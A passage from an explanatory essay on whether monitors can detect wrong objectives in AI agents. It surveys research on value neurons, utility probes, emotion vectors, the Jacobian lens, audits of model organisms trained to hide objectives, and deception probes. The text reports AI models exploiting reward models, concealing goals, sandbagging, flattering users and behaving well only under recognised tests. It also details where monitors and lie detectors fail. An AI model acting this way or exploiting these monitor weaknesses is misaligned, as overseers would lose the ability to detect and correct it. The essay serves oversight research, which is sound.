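If the solar-cell company instead builds its agent from a language model, the monitor has no labelled value signal to read. Some reinforcement learning methods train a critic alongside the language model, but developers discard it after training, and other methods don't use one. Reward models are also separate from the language model. If a deployed model contains anything like a norm read-out, researchers have to find it among the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word).

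There is one way to look for a value signal without opening the network. It relies on the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. If training with this penalty reached its ideal end point, π*, the reward r(y) for an answer y would follow from how much more likely the answer had become:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + c

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and c is the same for all answers to a given question. With β = 0.1, if training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the first must have earned about 0.14 more reward. Real training stops short of the ideal, and the formula can mislead. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested the formula on competition maths problems. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidate continuations, and they kept the one with the highest ratio. Accuracy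 averaged 63.5% over three models, compared with 66.1% when they picked at random. They had more success with signals inside the network.

### Decoded, used or pursued

Researchers usually look for such signals with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to read out one property. A successful probe shows only that the property can be decoded. Suppose the company's model contains an accurate estimate of the chance that the rival will sue. The model may use this estimate when it drafts a memo about legal risk without pursuing a low risk of lawsuits, which would mean choosing its plans to bring that about. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether a property can be decoded, whether the model uses it, and whether the model pursues it.

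| Claim | Intervention | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate can be decoded | Try the probe on new cases, including some where superficial clues point the wrong way. | The probe still predicts the risk. |
| The model uses it | Raise or lower the estimate inside the network and leave everything else alone. | The memo's assessment of the risk changes to match, and the writing is otherwise as good as before. |
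| The model pursues a low risk | Offer plans that trade a lower risk against other benefits, then block the usual way of lowering the risk. | The model gives up other benefits and finds a new way to lower the risk. |

Testing whether a network uses a value signal is easy to get wrong. The simplest intervention sets some of the network's units to zero, but this both removes the information they carry and puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, so its performance can drop for either reason. Steering, which adds a controlled amount of activity in one direction, is more informative if the model's behaviour then changes as the estimate would predict.

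A norm monitor could in principle work with a signal that can be decoded even if it doesn't affect behavior, such as the norm read-out with a weight of zero. But the designers train that read-out to be accurate, whereas a signal that researchers find in a language model may be a by-product. If the model doesn't use the signal, later training can degrade it without reducing performance. And if the monitor is meant to detect what the model is trying to do, it needs evidence that the model pursues what the signal represents.

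### A signal for getting the answer right

Xu and colleagues built a probe that takes the activity of one layer of a language model and outputs a single number. It learns by the same temporal-difference rule as the norm read-out, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested whether the probe's output at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, predicted a correct answer.

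Next, they removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The predictions stayed about as good even when less than 1% of the inputs remained. Xu and colleagues call the remaining units value neurons, after brain cells that represent how much an animal or person values something. They found the same pattern in Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and in models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The tasks included school maths, competition maths and science questions, and a revised version of the paper added coding and instruction following.

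Many of the same units turned up on different tasks. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the value neurons for school maths and for science questions overlapped by more than 0.6, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both sets. If each set had 100 units, they would share more than 75, compared with about 1 by chance.

The signal is fairly weak. AUC measures the probability that the probe gives a higher reading to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong, so a coin flip would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of tasks, the value neurons averaged 0.67, while asking a model how confident it was gave 0.52. But the length of the question alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets. Readings at the end of an answer were better, with an AUC mostly above 0.8 on another set of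 maths problems. A company that reads the signal before its agent acts would have to rely on the weaker readings taken before the answer.

Xu and colleagues also looked for what they call dopamine neurons, which track the prediction error. In the first version of the paper, they picked out cases where the model's initial expectation was badly wrong and found 50 units per layer whose activity dipped at unexpected failures and rose at unexpected successes. One of them, unit 1517 in layer 5, spiked when the model found the critical step in a solution and dropped when it made a mistake. In the revision, they trained a second probe to predict the error at each paragraph. Its correlation with the estimated errors was modest, about 0.28 on average across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Still, using this probe to pick among the four candidate continuations gave 72.3% accuracy, compared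 with 67.3% using the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct. A search program chose the high readings, so the experiment doesn't show that the model seeks them.

To test whether the model uses the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on competition maths dropped from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried. Zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%. The revision added a harder comparison, with four other features that language models are known to be sensitive to. In layer 2, removing the most damaging of these reduced accuracy to 65.8%, while removing the value neurons reduced it to 37.0%.

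The model clearly depends on these units, but they may not encode an expectation of success. In layer 5, the intervention cut accuracy to 1.2%. A student who has no idea whether they will pass an exam can usually still do some of the algebra, so the intervention probably destroyed more than a forecast. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, list unusually large activity in the chosen units as a possible confound, and suggest steering the units as a next step. If the model uses them as an estimate of success, lowering the estimate might make it check its work more often or switch methods without making it worse at arithmetic.

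The probe learned to predict correct answers, and none of these experiments measured anything about norms. A reading of 0.9 for one of the solar-cell agent's plans would mean that a grader will probably accept the result, and using the rival's data could easily raise that reading. The company could train a similar probe on its reviewers' records of violations, but the probe would also learn every mistake in those records. The results also don't show that the models pursue success. To test this, one could offer a model a choice between an easy question that it will certainly get right and a hard one whose answer would help the user more, then steer its estimate of success and see whether the choice changes.

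### Preferences recovered from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer. They compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

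P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula fits well only if the choices are consistent. A model that prefers x to y and y to z should seldom prefer z to x, and in the largest models such cycles occurred less than 1% of the time.

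They then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activity as it processed the description. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The preferences are therefore decodable, but this alone doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information when it chooses. A probe might learn that deaths are bad and parrots are pleasant from any network that represents the meaning of the text. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to steer the activity in the probe's direction and see whether the model's choices shift.

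Other results in the study suggest that the preferences are not just an artifact of the A-or-B format. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, and the starting situations lead to the good ending with probabilities of 70% and 20%. A value function would then assign the starting situations values of 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.

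This is the study's closest parallel to a critic, since the models rated situations by where they were likely to lead. But a model gives up nothing by picking the better of two descriptions. Evidence that it pursues what it rates highly would have to come from long tasks in which it meets obstacles and has to give something up.

The study gives a reason not to rely on what models say about their values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, although it may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly. That exchange rate comes from curves fitted to hypothetical choices, so it can't be treated as a forecast of what the model would do in a real emergency.

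### Emotions that change choices

There is better evidence that models use their representations of emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an emotion such as "blissful" or "hostile".

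They then gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, asked it to choose one from each pair, and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more strongly an activity's description activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

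Sofroniew and colleagues then added an emotion vector to the model's activity while it processed the descriptions of half the activities, and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against an equal rival would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the ones that best predicted preferences also tended to shift them most, with a correlation of 0.85. The vectors also changed how often the model engaged in blackmail, flattery and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

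In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) found emotion vectors in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and confirmed that they correlate with the model's preferences. This makes it less likely that the correlation is specific to one company's model.

So the model uses these representations, but it may not pursue them. A good mood can make people accept more invitations even if being in a good mood isn't their reason for going out. To test for pursuit, researchers could offer the model equally useful activities that differ only in how strongly they would later activate the "blissful" vector, and see whether it makes an extra effort to get the one with more activation.

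The vectors would also be hard for a monitor to interpret, because they track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which can be the user's or a story character's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represents the assistant's own mood. If the solar-cell company halted its agent whenever the "afraid" vector became active, a message from a frightened customer could stop it.

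### Words that a model is ready to say

An overseer who doesn't know which property to look for can't train a probe for it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a method that needs no such list. It measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the words that the model produces now or later. For layer ℓ, they compute the average

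J_ℓ = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ]

over many positions in 1,000 texts, where h_ℓ is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer. Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual conversion into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer.

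Some of the words relate directly to a model's aims. In a model trained to please flawed reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", and in one disposed to write malicious code it showed "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues knew what these models had learned, so they could match the words to the behaviour. The same words would be ambiguous in an unfamiliar model. In the solar-cell agent, "secretly" could refer to its own plan or to the rival's unpublished measurements. In another example, the lens showed that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised suspicious search results as someone else's attempt to manipulate it.

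Gurnee and colleagues also removed some of these representations. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test. Removing the representations behind those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This comes closer to testing what the model pursues, because it changes what the model takes the situation to be but leaves the available actions the same. If a model behaves well only when it represents the situation as a test, avoiding harm is probably not what it pursues.

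In their most relevant experiment for a norm monitor, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement, so the model was using representations of ethical concepts to decide what to do. However, this training also selects for the words that a monitor would read, which is the kind of pressure Yudkowsky warns about.

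The lens also misses a lot. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might detect "fraud" but not "theft of trade secrets". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed everything the lens can detect, the model struggled with more complex reasoning but could still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences. A model that has learned to break a norm out of habit might do so without any revealing word appearing in the lens's output.

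### Would the findings hold for a brain-like agent?

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that language models and reinforcement-learning agents are profoundly different classes of algorithm, so nobody can extrapolate from results on language models to the agents he has in mind. Because language models start by imitating people, they can write competent text before they receive any reward. MuZero, a program that learns board games and video games by reinforcement learning, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

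One finding by Xu and colleagues fits his view. They compared a Qwen model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning with two models trained from it using different kinds of reinforcement learning. The top 1% of value neurons in the original overlapped with those in each later model by 0.28 or 0.29, compared with 0.005 by chance. Much of the signal was therefore present before reinforcement learning. The original model could have learned it from text, where hard questions tend to look different from easy ones. In that case, the value neurons may represent knowledge about problems and have little to do with motivation, unlike the value function of a brain-like agent.

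The case against Byrnes is that language models are becoming more like the agents he describes. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train them on problems with checkable answers, as they did with the Qwen models that Xu and colleagues used in most of their experiments. For evidence of planning, *J-Space* (2026), a community article about the Jacobian lens, points to earlier work in which Anthropic traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of poetry in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using 20 scenarios they wrote, Mazeika and colleagues also found signs that larger models increasingly value situations for what they lead to. With enough reinforcement learning, an estimate of success that began as knowledge about exam questions could come to guide a model's choices much as a critic does.

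Byrnes expects imitation to limit what language models can work out for themselves, but his argument about values doesn't depend on that forecast. Even a very capable language model could have gotten its aims mainly from human text. Researchers could steer the value neurons in a series of models trained with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If reward is turning the signal into something like a critic, steering it should have a larger effect on which plans the models choose as that training increases. If the effect stays small, Byrnes's distinction would look stronger.

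Comparisons with the brain don't help much here. Xu and colleagues say that their analogy with value and dopamine neurons doesn't establish a biological correspondence. *How emotions affect LLMs*, by Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

These methods may also be hard to apply to other agents in practice. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so a probe that works then will keep working on similar inputs. Byrnes points out that a brain-like AGI would keep learning as it runs, and that a firm that paused it to reanalyse its thoughts could lose out to a more careless competitor. Xu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their probes may need retraining if the model's behaviour changes substantially. Byrnes also doubts that people could understand millions of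 learned concepts one by one, or that every concept would make sense to them even after careful study.

With Byrnes's design, the designers don't have to search for a signal. If the norm read-out counts towards the verdict on each thought, they also know that the agent uses it. They would still have to find out what the agent pursues, and the experiments on language models provide the least evidence about that.

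## Has inspection found wrong objectives in models where the answer was known?

Researchers can train a language model to have a particular aim or bad habit and to hide it when asked. They then see whether inspectors who don't know the answer can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for study. Inspecting model organisms is the closest available test of a monitor for inner misalignment, because the researchers know what the monitor should find. Inspectors have found many planted objectives, but their success has depended heavily on how the researchers planted them.

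### A model that tried to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models and to refuse to admit doing so. The solar-cell agent would have a similar fault if it aimed to satisfy its reviewers instead of respecting norms. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The techniques included the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into features that people can often name. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

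The result would mean less if the model had only memorised a set of tricks. But it also exploited reward-model biases that Marks and colleagues had held back for testing, which a model pursuing high scores would have reason to do, unlike one with a fixed list of habits. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rate this evidence against memorisation among the strongest in the field.

Still, this game involved only one model and four teams. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). A team also can't play the game again once it knows the answer. Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) held a similar game with models that deliberately did badly on tests, and access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify those models.

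### Fifty-six models and an automated inspector

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search any number of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, two on transcripts of an assistant displaying it and two on 40,000 invented documents about an assistant that has it. They also trained both models in each pair to hide the behaviour, using examples of answers that didn't reveal it. For one of the two, they added confessions as examples of what not to say.

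The inspector, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool. It ended each run by making ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the inspector had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, with a helper | 53.2% |
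| Answers whose first words the helper has chosen | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by getting the model to write something other than its usual kind of answer, without looking inside the network. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the inspector had models with this behaviour write users' messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and on two of the models the inspector found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs. The tools that use internal activity didn't help the inspector find this behaviour at all.

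The internal tools did help on models that had learned from documents and had seen only good examples of secrecy, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one such model, which had a bias against AI regulation, the inspector succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. But the tools made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on transcripts, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models that had also learned from rejected confessions. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from transcripts and rejected confessions.

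The inspector sometimes failed to follow up on relevant readings. One model cheated at programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests checked for. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the inspector kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which led the inspector to follow false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of raw tools, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Haiku 4.5.

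Every model had a planted behaviour and the inspector knew to look for one, so these success rates don't measure how often it would flag a model that had nothing wrong with it. The solar-cell company would need that figure too, because its agent may not have a wrong objective.

### How the planting affects the search

The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% raises the question of which kind of planted model best resembles one whose objective arose by accident. Szablewski and colleagues studied this in small models of about a billion parameters, using three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. This made it unlikely that a technique would find the quirk more easily in one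 model than in another just because that model showed it more often.

Few of the large differences that remained held across quirks, inspection techniques and base models, but one pattern did recur. Researchers usually add a quirk at the end, by briefly training the model on little else. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed the quirk into data the original developers had used for an earlier stage of training. This is more realistic, and the resulting models were often harder to read. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still.

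Although some planted objectives may be artificially easy to find, careless planting can also make inspection artificially hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows this by re-examining models that other researchers had released. The training had damaged many of them, and one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. The paper then examines the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens that converts a middle layer's activity directly into words. Across 19 of the models with harmless quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

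Their remedy is to average the planted model's weights, W₁, with those of the original, W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

At q = 1 the behaviour and any damage are at full strength, and at q = 0 both are gone. The builder looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and most of the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues built models with clinical biases this way, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and found that averaging preserved abilities better. The correlation comes from a small sample and doesn't prove that damage caused the missed quirks, but it does mean that an audit can fail because of a flaw in the test model rather than in the inspection technique.

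### Probes for deception

Detecting dishonesty is a narrower task than searching for an unknown objective. A deception probe is meant to respond whenever a model is being dishonest, whatever the subject. If such a probe were reliable, the solar-cell company could ask its agent whether a plan breaks any norms and use the probe to check whether the answer is honest.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code had set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe's score for an answer is the average across its tokens. With the threshold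 corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

The corrected probe could still be useful, depending largely on how rare deception is. If 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, it would catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 honest ones, so about 93% of its alarms would be false.

Detection also gets worse on unfamiliar lies. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, covers many types of lie, including some that models learned in training. Cooney and colleagues note that existing detectors scored near chance in many of its settings. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the detectors failed particularly when nobody could infer the lie from the transcript alone. A company would most want a probe in those cases, since an ordinary reader can catch the other lies.

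*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how a good average can hide this weakness. A detector for Llama 3.3 70B had an overall AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test came from a model that had not been told to deceive. On those, the AUC fell to 0.72 for a detector trained on the model's own answers and 0.53 for one trained on a fixed dataset. The other deceptive answers, about 96% of the total, were easier to detect, so the failure barely lowered the overall AUC.

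### What the probes respond to

A probe trained on models that were told to lie may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, the model was told to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The probes then scored two answers, (13) and [11], so the true answer broke the instruction and the false one followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes usually rated the false answer as more truthful, and the exception tended to give inverted readings on other tests.

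They also had models play people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. When the true and false answers both followed the flat-earther's instructions, the AUC of one probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues dropped from 0.86 to 0.44. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and it scored 0.98 on the same test. With better data, a simple probe can evidently learn to distinguish truth from obedience, but someone first had to suspect that the probe was confusing them. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that many more such confusions exist.

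*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) takes a more favourable view and claims that probes detect intent rather than content-specific patterns. Its probes were trained on simple statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and tested on ten datasets of quite different scenarios. This kind of transfer is evidence that the probes have not merely memorised topics or phrases. It is weaker evidence that they detect intent, because a representation of playing a part could transfer just as well.

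Measuring how well a probe detects strategic deception requires examples that are known to be strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough of these. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any notion of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice could have learned to respond to the name without any notion of what Alice believes.

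Role-play also makes the labels doubtful. One popular test casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with descriptions of its own posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming this. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the claim wasn't a lie.

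Researchers had hoped to avoid these problems by training a known belief into a model, but checking whether the training worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief. A solar-cell agent that says "no rival data used" might be lying, following a habit, or sincerely mistaken. Only lying should trigger a deception probe, but the company would want to stop the plan in all three cases.

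### Telling a false denial from a true one

Cooney and colleagues tried to make sure the labels were correct by using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours and kept only the denials that the model's own reasoning showed to be false. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

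Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.50. A probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type scored 0.85 on lies that models told because of a prompt, but 0.52 on models trained to lie. A badly placed threshold probably accounts for part of that drop, since the probe's AUC was still 0.75. A new probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the models trained to lie, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to select the cases.

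The test is circular, as they acknowledge. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a kind of lie detector, so the test can contain only lies that some method can expose.

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*, using seven hidden-goal models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which read six layers and many tokens at once, on 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation, or sometimes common knowledge, settles whether the assistant's statement is false. They then asked each model about the goal it had and about goals it didn't have, kept the answers in which it denied having the goal, and removed the written reasoning. The probe's score was the difference between its readings when the question "Did you respond truthfully?" was followed by "Yes" and by "No".

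A true denial and a false one could now have the same wording, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and just over 0.8 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender. For the last, which deliberately underperforms at maths, it was only 0.63. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect information a model has about its own aims. But the experimenters kept only the lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged, so the test of one monitor still depended on another.

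The probe tests whether a denial is false, so it can catch a wrong goal only if someone asks the agent about that goal. If the company asks its agent about bribery and sabotage but never about rivals' data, the agent can answer every question truthfully and the probe will correctly flag nothing. Byrnes's fixed list of questions has the same limit.

The probe also had no higher a median AUC than a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer "No" or "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. Across the eight models, the median was 0.913 for the simpler method and 0.908 for the probe. The models' concealment was evidently shallow enough to detect from the probabilities of their next word. Both methods might work less well on a model under stronger pressure to conceal its goal.

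The most awkward result for an auditor came from the model that Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained themselves, which steered business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may, in a sense, believe that it has no such goal. The probe would then be working properly, but an audit done while the goal was dormant would still find nothing. Something similar may explain why the probe's AUC on the maths model rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the model's underperformance.

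### Falsehoods in released models

Some evidence comes from models that experimenters had not tampered with. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to six models developed in China, which often repeat the Chinese government's position even when it is false. On all but the smallest model, every probe they tried separated false answers from true ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. But the researchers used only the clearest cases, as judged by an American model, and knew in advance which subjects to ask about. Cooney and colleagues, however, cite an earlier test, from 2025, in which probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed poorly on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

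Hollinsworth and colleagues also monitored AI agents at work, which is closer to what the solar-cell company needs. Some of the agents were told to pursue a hidden side task. In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, while the best monitor that read only the agents' actions had 0.977. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, a probe on one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 did, and the probe cost much less.

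These agents were again following instructions to misbehave, so the results don't show how the probe would respond to an aim an agent developed on its own. A 1% false-alarm rate per step also adds up over a long project, just as the monitor's 1% miss rate did over many plans. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

### What planted objectives can show

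There are good reasons to doubt that a method that finds planted objectives would also find ones that form by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerge more diffusely, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network. Researchers who plant a behaviour also have a written description to check an inspector's guesses against, whereas an objective that forms by accident may not match any short description. Smith and colleagues add that a trained-in behaviour may be only a reflex, and a tool that detects reflexes may not detect planning.

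The builders' strongest reply is that nobody has a collection of capable, misaligned models with known objectives, so the alternative is to use untested inspection tools. They can also plant objectives in different ways. A tool deserves more confidence if it works on models trained in many ways, and trained hard not to reveal what was planted, than if it works on only one kind. That is why Sheshadri and colleagues built four versions of each model and recommend testing on many types. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that, with present methods, a detector with a moderate signal can contribute to a wider audit. But a detector would have to be far more reliable than any they tested to support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% confidence".

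This reply works well for comparing tools but less well for clearing a particular model. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a wrong objective. Its inspection method misses 10% of planted objectives and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound models. If the method is equally good at finding unplanned objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it misses 60% of unplanned objectives, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%. The company's conclusion therefore depends on the miss rate for unplanned objectives, which tests on planted models don't measure.

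The CoinRun agents suggest a test somewhere between the two. Nobody planted their critic's preference for the wall, yet Langosco and colleagues could identify it because they knew what the training had left ambiguous. Marks, Sheshadri, Szablewski, Cooney and their colleagues all chose a behaviour and then trained it in. An audit of a language model whose wrong objective arose from ambiguous training would answer the objections better, although someone would have to establish what the objective was before the inspectors began.

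## Can a monitor detect that its own reading is unreliable?

Inspecting a model before release can't cover plans the agent thinks of later, so the solar-cell company would like an alarm that goes off whenever the agent considers a plan too unfamiliar for the norm read-out to assess. Detecting that a plan is unfamiliar looks easier than determining whether it breaks a norm. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect unfamiliar plans by monitoring an agent's thoughts, and he suggests four signs it could check for. He hasn't tested them, and he is less confident in his opinions on this subject than in almost any others in his series.

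### Four warning signs

Wide uncertainty in a read-out is one sign that its reading is unreliable. A reading of 2% doesn't show whether it is based on thousands of similar plans or on none. To find out, the company can train several read-outs, called an ensemble, on the same labels from different random starting points and measure how much their readings differ.

In the earlier read-out m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, x₁ stands for the concept of a rival's data and x₂ for the contractor's file-sharing service. Both concepts were active in every violation in training, so each update changed both weights equally and preserved any initial difference between them. Five read-outs with different starting weights might end up with w₁ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and w₂ at 1 − w₁. All five give a reading of 1 for a download of the rival's data through the service. For the plan to copy the data from a lost laptop,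 their readings range from 0.1 to 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The monitor can use this spread to detect that training did not determine the reading for this plan.

The program can also watch for read-outs that diverge in new ways. Plans that break no norms usually please the supervisor, so suppose that a safety score (1 minus the norm reading) and expected approval have a correlation of ρ = 0.9. Let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which a plan's two scores differ from their averages. A common measure of how unusual the combination is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

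d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

If both scores are one standard deviation above average, d² is about 1. If the safety score is one standard deviation above average and the approval score is one below, d² is 20, although neither score is unusual by itself. With normally distributed scores, only about 1 in 22,000 ordinary plans would have a d² that high. The plan to use the rival's data might also reach that level, because it had a norm reading of 2% but very little expected approval.

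More read-outs allow more comparisons but also produce more false alarms. Byrnes has floated adding 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, purely for monitoring. They would form about 450 million pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 22,000 chance of looking this odd on an ordinary plan, about 20,000 pairs would do so each time, so the program would need a much stricter threshold or a single test for the whole pattern.

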